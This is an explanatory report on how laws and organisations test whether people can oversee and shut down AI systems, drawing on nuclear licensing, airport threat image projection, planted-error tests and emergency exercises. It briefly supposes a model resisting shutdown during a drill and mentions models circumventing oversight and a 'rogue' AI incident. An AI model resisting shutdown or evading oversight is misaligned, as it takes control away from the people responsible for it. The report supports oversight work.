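Several US states regulate the companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company responds to critical safety incidents and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent oversight.

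SB 53 therefore mainly requires developers to produce documents, but it also requires them to "comply with" what they write. If a developer promises in its framework to run a shutdown drill every six months, skipping one could break the law, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that promises no drills avoids this risk, so the law may discourage specific promises. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it in 2024, and SB 53 has no equivalent requirement.

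From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Such a report can reveal that oversight failed, but only after the failure.

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028 and will give an outsider a yearly opportunity to ask for proof that people can stop a model. But auditors who check a company against its own framework will look for a record of a shutdown drill only if the framework promises one.

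Congress may override some of these laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in areas including third-party audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since published an outline that would let more protective state laws stand, but no new bill text.

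### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to issue rules on shutting down very large AI systems. Companies would have to "maintain a technical capability" to stop a system from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

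No clause requires a company to test its ability to shut a system down. The department would have to publish shutdown standards, but following them would be voluntary. The only mandatory check comes after the department has decided that a serious incident has occurred and issued an emergency order. The company must then carry out the order "as soon as practicable" and confirm that it has, and the department must verify this through an audit, an inspection or technical data. A company that runs no drills of its own would therefore not fully test its shutdown process until a real emergency.

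Measured against the five demands, the bill would set almost no requirements for the overseers. It would require a company to have the equipment, but not to name the person who decides to use it, train that person or set a time limit. An AI company with a working switch but nobody authorised to use it at three in the morning could argue that it had maintained the technical capability.

Two other clauses would affect companies that do run drills. A technical defect that puts a company in breach does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, so a company that finds a broken switch in a drill has time to fix it without a penalty. But because the 30 days start only on discovery, a company that never looks can leave the switch broken without triggering the deadline. The bill also excludes anything that happens during "structured testing" from the incidents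 that companies must report. If a model resisted shutdown in a drill, the company could learn from it without having to tell the department. This makes drills less risky for companies but gives the regulator less information.

The department might require a drill in its own rules, arguing that nobody can maintain a capability without checking it. It would also have to consider how a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to require plans for moving dependent services to a backup system. The bill does not instruct the department to test those plans.

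In late November the bill was still with the House Committee on Homeland Security, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, newly elected as House Democrats' caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. He was also drafting a bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure. Other proposals from July would have the models tested. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. It also describes Senator Mark Warner's proposal that companies submit such models to the National Security Agency before release.

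| Rule | Strongest demand about oversight | What a failed test would count against | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 26 | Name and train overseers | The AI system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Has a clause on testing for automation bias | Unsettled | Draft |
| NIST MAP 3.5 | Assess the oversight process | No test required | Voluntary |
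| OMB M-25-21 | Assess the operators | No pass mark set | Binding on federal agencies |
| Directive 3000.09 | Demonstrate the weapon's performance with typical users | The weapon | Version of January 2023 |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Document and follow a framework | No test required | In force; from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo an annual independent audit | Depends on the audit's criteria | Audits from 2028 |
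| AI Kill Switch Act | Maintain the means of shutdown | No test required before an emergency | In committee |

### Nuclear operators, who can fail

US nuclear plant operators must demonstrate their competence in tests. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania misread what was happening in a reactor and cut back its emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. In 1982 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set requirements for simulator training, operating tests and requalification examinations.

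Everyone who operates a reactor's controls needs a personal licence from the NRC, and keeping it depends on continued performance. As the regulations stood in 2025, they included these requirements:

| Requirement | Frequency | Content | Consequence of falling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating test | Every year | Recognising alarms, interpreting instruments, operating emergency systems and working as a control-room team | The NRC may require more training, and proof of its completion, before the operator returns to licensed duties |
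| Written examination | Once in each requalification programme, which lasts up to 24 months | The plant's design, procedures and safety limits | The same |
| Time on the job | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter | Performing the licensed role | At least 40 hours of supervised shift work before resuming the role alone |
| Emergency exercise | Every two years | The plant's staff respond to a staged accident, together with state and local authorities | The plant must correct weaknesses, and the NRC can require a repeat |

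The operating test usually takes place partly in a simulator that reproduces the plant's own control room. For example, an examiner can make the automatic shutdown fail and watch whether the crew notices and shuts the reactor down by hand. The hospital equivalent would be a night shift on which the haemorrhage detector stops flagging bleeds and the radiologists have to notice, switch it off and prioritise the waiting scans themselves.

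The rule requires quarterly shifts to keep operators in practice between annual tests. An operator who passed a test in January but then spent six months in an office might have lost some skill or missed changes to the plant.

In the emergency exercises, the NRC assesses the plant's staff, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency assesses the authorities outside the plant. A plant has to vary its scenarios over an eight-year cycle. Some must involve an attack on the site, and at least one must involve little or no release of radiation, so that staff can't assume the worst and order an evacuation every time. The regulations also require scenarios to avoid "preconditioning of participants", meaning that people shouldn't be able to respond correctly just because they know what is coming.

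An organisation that does badly can face enforcement action as well as damage to its reputation. If the NRC finds that a plant's emergency preparedness no longer gives reasonable assurance of protecting the public, the plant has four months to correct the deficiencies. If the plant doesn't, the NRC must decide whether to shut the reactor down or take other enforcement action.

The system still relies heavily on the companies, which write and run most of the requalification tests themselves, while the NRC inspects a sample. Until 1994, every operator also had to pass a test conducted by the NRC during each six-year licence. A company that fails its own operators has to take them off shift, so it has a reason to set easy tests. A separate rule forbids compromising the integrity of an examination, but the rehearsed test described by the Union of Concerned Scientists shows that a plant can still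 coach its staff too closely for a test. The details may also change, because the president ordered the NRC in May 2025 to revise its regulations wholesale.

It would be hard to prove that the examinations made reactors safer, because the industry also changed its equipment, procedures and staffing after Three Mile Island. But the system does show that a regulator can make individual overseers pass recurring tests without halting an industry.

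Copying the nuclear approach for AI would be difficult. The United States has fewer than a hundred large power reactors. Their designs change slowly, and engineers have studied their most serious accident sequences for decades. Thousands of organisations use high-risk AI, and a provider may change a system several times a year in ways that create unfamiliar faults. A small clinic could not maintain its own simulator for each tool, but many hospitals could use one set of test cases for the same haemorrhage detector, much as operators of reactors with the same design can share what they learn.

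### Proposals to make testing compulsory

European researchers argued for compulsory tests while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act. Laux starts from the idea in democratic theory that institutions earn trust by building in distrust. Elections and courts, for example, exist partly because officials may be incompetent or corrupt. Laux applies the same reasoning to overseers, who may lack the skill to catch an AI's errors or have an incentive not to try.

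From this, Laux derives six principles for designing oversight. Under the principle of justification, an institution should be able to show that its overseers are competent. Laux largely supports Green's demand for experimental evidence before a government uses an algorithm. The tests would have to be local, because some people rely too much on algorithms and others reject good advice from them, and general research cannot establish how a particular group will behave with a particular system. Laux would also test the effects of incentives, such as having too little time to form an independent view.

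Under the principle of transparency, Laux wants institutions, especially in the public sector, to publish the results in a form that ordinary citizens can understand. Technical standards under the AI Act should require disclosure of how overseers perform. This isn't strictly a duty to test, but a hospital can't disclose performance it has never measured. The standards would still have to specify how to measure performance, since an override rate alone is a poor guide to how many errors overseers catch.

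According to Laux, this approach works less well for fairness than for safety. People can usually agree that fewer deaths and injuries are better, so a safety test has a workable benchmark. They agree less about what makes a hiring decision fair, and a precise score for overseers' fairness could create an illusion of certainty about a disputed value. Laux also does not want test results to be used to argue for removing people from control.

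*Human Oversight Done Right* (2023), by Walter, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, makes the more direct case for a mandate. It proposes adding tests of oversight to the conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows before sale that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The tests would determine whether people can judge the quality of the AI's advice and overrule it when necessary.

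Tests need to measure those abilities separately. In an online experiment by Biermann, Horton and Walter, a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more participants identify the bias but did not improve decisions on average. Feedback on participants' past decisions improved both. Walter therefore suggests including feedback in the tests where feasible, but notes that it works best when the algorithm, task and overseer stay the same.

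In its simplest form, Walter's test compares the results under human oversight with those the AI would have produced alone. The radiologist in the first example corrected 40 of the tool's 50 errors but wrongly rejected 19 sound readings, which would leave 10 + 19 = 29 wrong results instead of 50. If the radiologist had corrected only 15 errors and rejected the same 19 sound readings, there would be 35 + 19 = 54 wrong results, slightly more than the tool would have produced alone. A real test should weight the two kinds of mistake by the harm they do before comparing the totals.

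A commentary in The Parliament Magazine proposes a stricter method, which is to include randomised controlled trials in the conformity assessment. Researchers would randomly assign cases or overseers to different oversight arrangements, so that any difference in results is likely to come from the arrangement. A hospital could not ethically leave some emergency patients' scans unchecked for a trial, but researchers could use old scans with known diagnoses.

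The two proposals differ on what should happen when human oversight fails a test. Walter would limit or prohibit oversight that fails to prevent harm or makes it worse. The commentary proposes keeping the AI system out of use in its current form if oversight cannot prevent its biases. The right response depends on why the test went badly. If people mostly spoil the decisions of a very accurate system, removing the people may help. But if they fail to catch a poor system's errors, it would be better to withdraw the system, because removing the people would leave the errors in place.

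Legislators adopted neither proposal. The Act as passed in 2024 does not explicitly require anyone to test how well overseers perform, and the delay to the high-risk rules has not added such a requirement.

### Checklists or experiments

Someone still has to decide how auditors should check compliance with existing rules. Langer and colleagues describe methods ranging from simple checklists to controlled experiments.

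Besides costing little, a checklist lets a small company see in advance what it has to do, and different auditors using it should reach similar conclusions. Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, legal uncertainty could put small businesses off using AI at all. But an auditor could keep adding requirements to the list, such as a maximum shift length, a minimum number of breaks or a required qualification, and still not know whether anyone catches errors.

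An experiment measures that directly, and it can also help an organisation improve. A hospital could compare two versions of the screen, or two shift lengths, and keep whichever helps radiologists catch more bleeds. But experiments are expensive, one study may not be enough for a reliable conclusion, and it is unclear how often to repeat them. The published version of the paper, *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements*, lists when to update compliance testing among the main complications.

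Suppose a radiologist encounters 20 planted faults over 67 shifts, as in the earlier example, and catches 16 of them (80%). With so few faults, the radiologist's true detection rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%, so the hospital can't be confident that it falls short of a 90% target. If the provider updates the tool every two months, the hospital may have to restart the test before finishing it.

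Hospitals could pool their results. If 50 hospitals using the same tool each tested its radiologists on four faults, and the radiologists caught 160 of the 200, the plausible range for the catch rate would narrow to about 74% to 85%. Each hospital would need to do little testing. But the average could include a hospital whose radiologists caught none of their four, so pooling is better for judging whether a tool can be overseen than for judging a particular team.

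Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by moving to an experiment when a checklist result is not clear enough. But a bad arrangement can produce a very clear result on a checklist. In the earlier example of 200 hospitals, 85 of the 100 whose oversight did not work had complete paperwork. An inspector who ran exercises only where the paperwork raised doubts would never test those 85.

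It would be better to base testing on the stakes. A regulator could require every organisation to pass the checklist, which would catch some bad arrangements with little effort, and then require a demonstration wherever an uncorrected error could kill someone or do other serious and irreversible harm. For lower-risk uses, it could test a random sample each year, so that even organisations with excellent documents would have a reason to find out whether their overseers could pass.

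## Testing reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can test whether its reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes by using *planted errors*, which are known faults that a tester deliberately puts into the material they review. Because the tester already knows the right answer, the organisation doesn't have to wait for a rare failure or guess what an empty override log means. Testers can plant errors in scans, code, benefit decisions or even a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

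### Running a test

At the hospital with the haemorrhage detector, a test could have seven steps:

1. Choose the faults that matter. The safety team lists mistakes that could hurt a patient and that a radiologist is supposed to catch, such as a missed bleed or a result attached to the wrong patient's file.
2. Build realistic examples. The team takes old scans with confirmed diagnoses and gives each one a wrong result in the tool's usual format. It also prepares old scans with correct results, so that it can measure false alarms.
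3. Mix the examples into normal work. They appear in the queue among the night's real patients at a rate the team has chosen, such as one scan in 100. The radiologists know that the hospital runs such tests, but not when.
4. Block any real effect. The software holds every report on a planted case, so no surgeon acts on it and nothing enters a real patient's file.
5. Record the response. The log shows whether the radiologist noticed the fault, what they did about it and how long they took, because a count of detections alone would overstate the department's capacity.
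6. Give feedback. Soon afterwards, the radiologist learns what the fault was and whether they dealt with it correctly.
7. Retest. After changing the training, the screen or the workload, the team repeats the test with new examples, because radiologists may remember the old ones.

A planted error has to be a real error, or people will be marked down for good judgement. *Tampered ML* (2026) puts flaws into the designs of machine-learning experiments to see whether AI models notice them, and has human reviewers vet the flaws. The reviewers see the original and altered designs side by side, without knowing which is which, and choose the sounder one. They then learn what the flaw was and judge it valid, ambiguous or invalid. Two senior radiologists could vet the hospital's examples in the same way, and the team could discard any they disagreed on.

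The equipment needs a trial run too. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), researchers gave an AI reviewer financial drafts, some with a wrong figure, and a tool for looking up the correct numbers. Partway through, they found that lookups for three companies were failing because the companies' names contained an invisible formatting character. A hospital with a similar software fault could blame its radiologists for missing errors they had been unable to check for.

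### Scoring the answers

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that oversight depends on people reliably detecting errors, and that signal detection theory can help explain when they do. A tester can calculate a reviewer's sensitivity (d′) and criterion for rejecting an output (c) from the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas for people checking AI-assisted work:

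d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Suppose a radiologist catches 80% of planted errors and wrongly rejects 10% of sound results. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28:

d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12

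c = −½ × (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22

A reviewer who rejected outputs at random would have a sensitivity of 0, so 2.12 means that this radiologist tells good results from bad ones fairly well. The radiologist's criterion of 0.22 is a slight leaning towards accepting the tool's results, since 0 would mean no leaning either way.

The detection rate alone can't distinguish a skilled reviewer from a suspicious one. The table below compares this radiologist, A, with two invented colleagues. Each reads 1,000 scans, 20 of which the tool got wrong.

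| Radiologist | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Errors caught | Sound results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 16 | 98 |
| B | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 | 16 | 490 |
| C | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 | 18 | 196 |

A and B have the same detection rate, but B achieves it by also rejecting half of the tool's correct results. A and C are equally good at telling faulty results from sound ones, and C appears better only because C rejects results more readily. If A took a training course and then scored like C, the hospital might conclude that the course had improved A's skill when it had only made A more suspicious.

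C's approach might still be worthwhile. C catches two more errors than A but also rejects 98 more sound results, so its approach is better if missing an error is more than 49 times as harmful as rejecting a sound result. That may well be true when the error is a missed brain bleed, but it probably isn't for a tool that sorts job applications.

The two scores also point to different remedies. A reviewer with low sensitivity may need better information, more time or more training in what the tool's errors look like. A reviewer with good sensitivity but a badly placed criterion may need clearer instructions about which mistakes matter most, or may need their manager to stop complaining about overrides. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI models that oversee other AI models. A model's accuracy can change because the model has become better at telling correct work from faulty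 work or because it has become more inclined to reject, and a single accuracy score doesn't show which.

People also have this problem. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares two kinds of AI decision aid and finds that people can perform equally well with both while applying different standards of evidence. Subject expertise did not prevent this shift. If a hospital replaced one screen design with another, its radiologists could therefore begin to make a more dangerous mix of mistakes without any change in overall accuracy.

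In a small test, a reviewer may catch every planted error, and sensitivity then can't be calculated because z is infinite for a detection rate of 100%. The usual correction adds half an error to the number caught and one to the number planted, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%. The tester corrects the false-alarm rate in the same way. A sensitivity based on ten errors is still a rough estimate, because the correction adds no information.

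### How many errors to plant

If a radiologist catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the 95% range for the true detection rate is about 67% to 89%. If the radiologist catches 8 of 10, the range is 49% to 94%, which is too wide to reliably tell a poor reviewer from an excellent one.

A hospital may want to show that its radiologists miss fewer than 5% of errors. If the true miss rate were exactly 5%, the chance of catching *n* planted errors in a row would be 0.95<sup>n</sup>. This falls below 5% when *n* reaches 59:

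0.95<sup>59</sup> ≈ 0.048

The hospital must therefore plant 59 errors, and the radiologist must catch them all, before it can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. Even a radiologist who misses only 2% of errors has about a 30% chance of catching all 59. A longer test can allow one miss in 93 planted errors, or two in 124. The same radiologist has a 55% chance of passing the 124-error test.

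These figures apply to one kind of fault, so a hospital worried about four kinds would need 236 planted errors to make the same claim about each.

The planting rate determines how long the test takes. A radiologist who reads 60 scans a shift, with one planted error in every 200 scans, needs about 197 shifts to see 59 errors. If 3% of scans had planted errors, it would take about 33 shifts, but the errors would no longer be rare.

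### Planted threats at airports

Airports have planted errors in routine work for decades. Security screeners examine X-ray images of passengers' bags for bombs, guns and knives, and almost never see a real bomb. Many airports use *threat image projection*, in which the X-ray machine inserts a stored picture of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the machine removes the picture and the screener examines the bag again; otherwise, staff search the bag.

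The largest analysis of such data cited here is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. It covers almost 1.2 million planted images, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. The system aimed to plant a threat in 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew that it was monitoring them.

The first thing Buser and colleagues examined was *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners and not from luck. They found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the images were hard enough for screeners to miss more than one in ten. A longstanding formula in psychological testing, which fitted their data well, predicts how reliability grows when a test becomes *k* times as long:

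new reliability = (k × old reliability) ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × old reliability]

Doubling the images from 100 to 200 therefore raises the reliability from 0.7 to 1.4 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.82. Reaching 0.9 takes nearly 400 images. Reliability matters for fairness to staff when a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, and Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 in such cases, ideally more than 0.9. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for comparing groups, for example to evaluate new equipment.

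The test's reliability fell over the four years as the screeners' scores rose, because it was harder to distinguish between screeners when more of them were close to a perfect score. The screeners may have become better at finding weapons, or they may have come to recognise the stored pictures, and the data can't show which. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

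Buser and colleagues also checked whether good scores on planted images carried over to real objects. The airport regularly sent people through security with hidden weapons, and screeners caught the weapon in 79% of the 1,184 tests they analysed. Screeners who scored one standard deviation above average on the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of catching the weapon. But screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real objects, so an airport shouldn't assume that someone who scores 90% on the images would stop 90% of real weapons.

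Some planted images are easy to spot because they look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, gave 83 screeners a simulated screening task with 600 images from a real airport. In almost one image in six, the weapon lay at an unnatural angle to the items around it, which made it easier to find. They estimate that without this clue the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The effect is small, and airports can reduce it by projecting weapons into moderately full bags, where they look more natural than among loose items in a tray. A hospital could run a similar check by asking radiologists to guess which results in a mixed set were planted. If they guess much better than chance, they are partly detecting signs that the results were planted.

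The airport data show how many threats the screeners caught but not how often they raised a false alarm. The system recorded only a total for rejected bags, many of which contained forbidden liquids or laptops that passengers had failed to take out. Buser and colleagues therefore couldn't calculate sensitivity or the criterion, and a screener could have raised their score partly by becoming more suspicious.

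In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also uses planted images to keep screeners attentive and to monitor them. Managers must review the results every month and send anyone below a secret target for more training. The agency replaces images that are too easy and reconsiders those that nearly everyone misses. But *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that nearly 14% of airports had submitted no results in the 2013 fiscal year. One reason was that TSA had turned the feature off on some new X-ray machines because of software problems, so screeners using those machines were not being tested this way even though the programme existed on paper.

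### The 2015 covert tests

Planted images test only the person looking at the screen. To test a whole checkpoint, the US Department of Homeland Security sends people through it with mock explosives and banned weapons. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, ABC News, 2015) reported that testers got through in 67 of 70 attempts, according to officials briefed on the results. Government officials later confirmed the figure to CNN, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA screeners failed to detect banned explosives, weapons at multiple airports*. Seventy attempts are enough to establish a very high failure rate, though too few to measure a low one precisely. The 95% range for the true failure rate runs from about 88% to 99%.

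In one attempt, a tester set off the metal detector, and the screener who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back. A planted X-ray image could not have revealed this weakness. The American result is not directly comparable with the European airport's 79% success rate, because the American tests included pat-downs and the European figure covers only bags at X-ray machines. The tests may also have differed in difficulty.

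The department has kept the detailed results classified. Roth's *TSA* (2015), the inspector general's testimony to Congress that November, adds that the tests covered eight airports, with consistent results at all of them, and that technology, procedures and people had all failed. The testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training, so an earlier defence of the agency's poor results hardly applies to them. A former head of TSA had called the agency's own testers "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit.

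Who runs the test can affect the result. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations describes a Government Accountability Office finding that TSA screeners did much better in covert tests run by officers from their own airports than in tests run by outside contractors. Perhaps the screeners recognised their colleagues, or the colleagues chose easier hiding places. According to GAO, TSA was still looking for the cause in 2016. GAO also found that TSA did not track whether anyone carried out the recommendations from its covert tests, and reports that the inspector general still found deficiencies in screeners' performance when testing them again in 2017. The hospital would be wise to let someone from outside the radiology department choose the planted errors, and to make a named person responsible for acting on the results.

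### Forced errors in AI systems

In its guide to human oversight under the AI Act, Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA, 2025) recommends a form of planted-error testing for high-risk AI. A "forced error" mode makes the system deliberately produce some wrong outputs to test whether people trust it too much. The provider builds the mode into the system and explains it in the manuals. The deployer uses it before the system goes live and as a training exercise, and analyses how people respond.

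AESIA gives two invented examples. In one, a system that controls insulin pumps proposes an unsuitable dose for a patient with abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. In the other, a system for awarding social aid proposes an amount that doesn't match a family's income and needs, and the official has to correct it. Both tasks test whether the reviewer can correct an error as well as detect it, since a doctor who rejected the dose but entered another dangerous one would fail.

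The mode goes further than Article 14's requirement that people be aware of automation bias, because a forced error shows whether they resist it. But the guide is not legally binding. It sets no planting rate, number of errors or pass mark, and does not call for false alarms, so a deployer could follow it by showing each doctor a single, obviously wrong dose.

AESIA restricts forced errors to test environments because in live use they could cause a real mistake, but this makes the test less realistic. A doctor who logs in to a training system expects something to go wrong, has no other patients waiting and may check every dose with unusual care. The guide recommends using data and cases like those in live use, which makes the test more realistic, but the doctor still expects errors. A forced-error session is therefore a good way to find doctors who can't recognise a bad dose even when they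 are looking for one, but it is much weaker evidence that the others would notice one when busy.

Researchers have also planted errors in AI advice given to people. Qazi, Ali and colleagues did this in their experiment with AI-trained doctors, but they measured the harm done by bad advice, not how often each doctor catches errors at work.

Much of the newest work plants errors for AI reviewers instead of human ones. Its detection rates don't apply to people, but it shows how strongly a score depends on what the tester plants. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.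 A test built only from inserted mistakes would not have revealed this weakness. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the system that caught 71 errors might also have objected to much sound work.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 357 errors of varying subtlety in papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The strongest systems caught between 57% and 73% of the subtlest errors, while the weakest missed most errors even when they were blatant. One tool caught 53% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers but only 9% of the faulty citations. Its overall score of 41% would mislead anyone using the tool to check references. A hospital should likewise grade its planted errors by difficulty and report results separately for each kind of error.

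### Limits of the method

Planting errors makes errors more common, which makes reviewers more alert. If the haemorrhage detector is wrong once in 1,000 scans and the hospital plants an error in one scan in 100, radiologists will see about 11 times as many errors as before. *Counting the Bandages* shows that expectations can matter a lot, at least for an AI reviewer. When the researchers told the reviewer that 3% of drafts contained an error, although the true figure was 30%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft, in a task where nine were enough to find every error.

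A hospital can reduce the distortion by planting fewer errors over a longer period. It could also test at two rates and see how far detection falls at the lower one. Airports plant threats permanently, partly to make screeners more alert. The scores then measure how screeners perform in their normal working conditions, but only while the planting continues. A hospital that tested its radiologists for three months and then stopped would know only how they performed during those months.

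In the example above, permanent planting would make ten of every 11 faults fake, so a radiologist who found one could reasonably assume it was a test. Buser and colleagues warn of a related mistake at airports, where screeners who see threats only in planted images may assume a bag is safe once the machine indicates that it has planted nothing. The remedy is to require reviewers to respond fully to every fault before telling them whether it was planted. Airports also need covert tests with real objects, so that screeners have some reason to expect threats the machine didn't plant.

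Testers can plant only the faults they think of. A new version of the haemorrhage detector might fail in a way that nobody at the hospital has imagined, and reviewers who caught every fault planted last year might still miss it. Testers can widen the range, though not to every possible fault, by using errors from other hospitals, asking outsiders to design some of the examples, and including omissions as well as wrong statements. They can also have a second radiologist reread a random sample of real cases, which may turn up kinds of error that no one planted.

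Unfair decisions are harder to plant than wrong diagnoses because, as Langer and colleagues note, fairness has several definitions and a system cannot satisfy all of them at once. Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 30 of 100 men and 15 of 50 women. The tool is fair by a standard that compares shortlisting rates, since both are 30%. But suppose also that 30 of the men and 20 of the women were well qualified, and that the tool shortlisted only qualified people. It then chose all the qualified men but only three-quarters of the qualified women, so it is unfair by a standard that compares qualified candidates. A reviewer's objection to the shortlist would count as a false alarm under the first standard and a detection under the second.

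Langer, Baum and Schlicker accept this and say that anyone who applies signal detection theory to fairness has to choose a standard first. The employer could write down its standard and plant cases that clearly violate it, such as two otherwise identical applications that get different scores because one has a woman's name. The test would measure whether reviewers can apply that standard, but it couldn't show that the standard is right, and people who reject it would have no reason to be reassured by the test result. Some unfairness appears only across many decisions, so the tester would have to plant a pattern in a batch of applications and show reviewers the whole batch.

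Staff may see planted errors as their employer's way of spying on them or catching them out. They have good reason to worry, since some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores on planted images. A good reviewer can easily score badly on a short test. A radiologist who catches 85% of errors in the long run has about an 18% chance of catching seven or fewer out of ten. An employer can tell staff in advance that it plants errors, let them see their own results, and use small samples only to judge the department's tools and workload. If it wants to use scores against individuals, it needs far more data on each person. Some reviewers may welcome the feedback, because people who check a reliable system seldom find out whether they are doing it well.

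The hardest constraint is that a test must not harm the people whose cases the reviewers handle. Changing the AI's result for a real patient would be dangerous. If the radiologist missed the planted error and the software failed to hold the report, the hospital would have caused a misdiagnosis. Using old scans under invented names removes most of that risk and still lets the hospital run the test during a normal shift. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe used a similar method in their breast-screening study.

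Planted scans take up radiologists' time. If one takes five minutes to read and appears at the front of an emergency queue, a real patient with a bleed waits five minutes longer. The hospital can put planted cases behind urgent ones and suspend them when the department is overloaded, but it then learns less about the nights when errors are most likely. It could use a simulator to test radiologists under those conditions. It should also keep a register of every planted case and check at the end of each shift that all of them have been removed from the system, so that no surgeon sees a report on an invented patient.

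## Exercises in stopping an AI system

A reviewer who catches a planted error only has to correct one output, but switching off the whole system usually requires several people to act together. One of them needs the authority to decide, and the group may never have done this before. An organisation can test whether they are able to do it by staging an *exercise*, in which people carry out a procedure, or talk it through, while somebody assesses them.

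Checking that the stop button works is not enough. NIST's guidance on preparing for computer emergencies distinguishes between training people, exercising plans and testing systems. A technician who presses the haemorrhage detector's stop button on a Sunday morning and sees the flags disappear has tested the system, but hasn't shown that the radiologist on duty at three in the morning would press the button or even knows where it is.

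### From a discussion to a full stop

NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities*, by Grance, Nolan and colleagues, focuses on two kinds of exercise. In a *tabletop exercise*, a facilitator presents an emergency to people in a room and asks what each of them would do. Nobody uses any equipment. In a *functional exercise*, people perform their actual duties in response to a simulated emergency. *What is a cyber exercise*, a course page from the Finnish university JAMK, reproduces NIST's definitions.

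Functional exercises run in real time but usually only simulate the movement of people and equipment, according to the State of Tennessee's *Exercise Types*. Controllers feed scripted events to the participants at set times. Other staff can play people outside the room, such as a vendor's help desk.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) adds two kinds of exercise. A *drill* practises one function, such as reaching the person on call. In a *full-scale exercise*, several organisations carry out the response on site. The California Hospital Association's *Hospital Disaster Preparedness* gives the example of firefighters decontaminating mock victims. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* groups drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises together because participants in all three react to the scenario instead of discussing it.

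These agencies designed their categories for disasters and computer failures, so the categories need some adaptation for AI. The closest equivalent of a full-scale exercise is to stop a live AI service and have everyone who depends on it work without it.

| Exercise | Example at the hospital | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Staff discuss what they would do if the detector failed at night | Gaps in the plan, such as the lack of a deputy | Whether anyone would notice the failure, or how long each step takes |
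| Drill | A tester phones the on-call decision-maker at 3 am | How fast and reliable one step is | Whether the steps work together |
| Functional | A spare crew works a simulated night with a copy of the detector | How long people take to notice, decide and stop, and whether they stop needlessly | Effects on other departments and software |
| Full-scale | The hospital switches off the live detector | Whether the stop works everywhere and staff can cope without the tool | How often staff would succeed, because the hospital can't repeat it often |

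Success in a tabletop exercise is weak evidence that a hospital can stop an AI system. Participants can easily agree that the clinical lead would suspend the detector, but during a real incident at night, the lead's phone may be off. Failure is much more informative, because if participants can't work out who is allowed to switch off the detector even in a daytime discussion, the hospital has a problem that no more expensive exercise is needed to reveal.

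### A stop exercise, hour by hour

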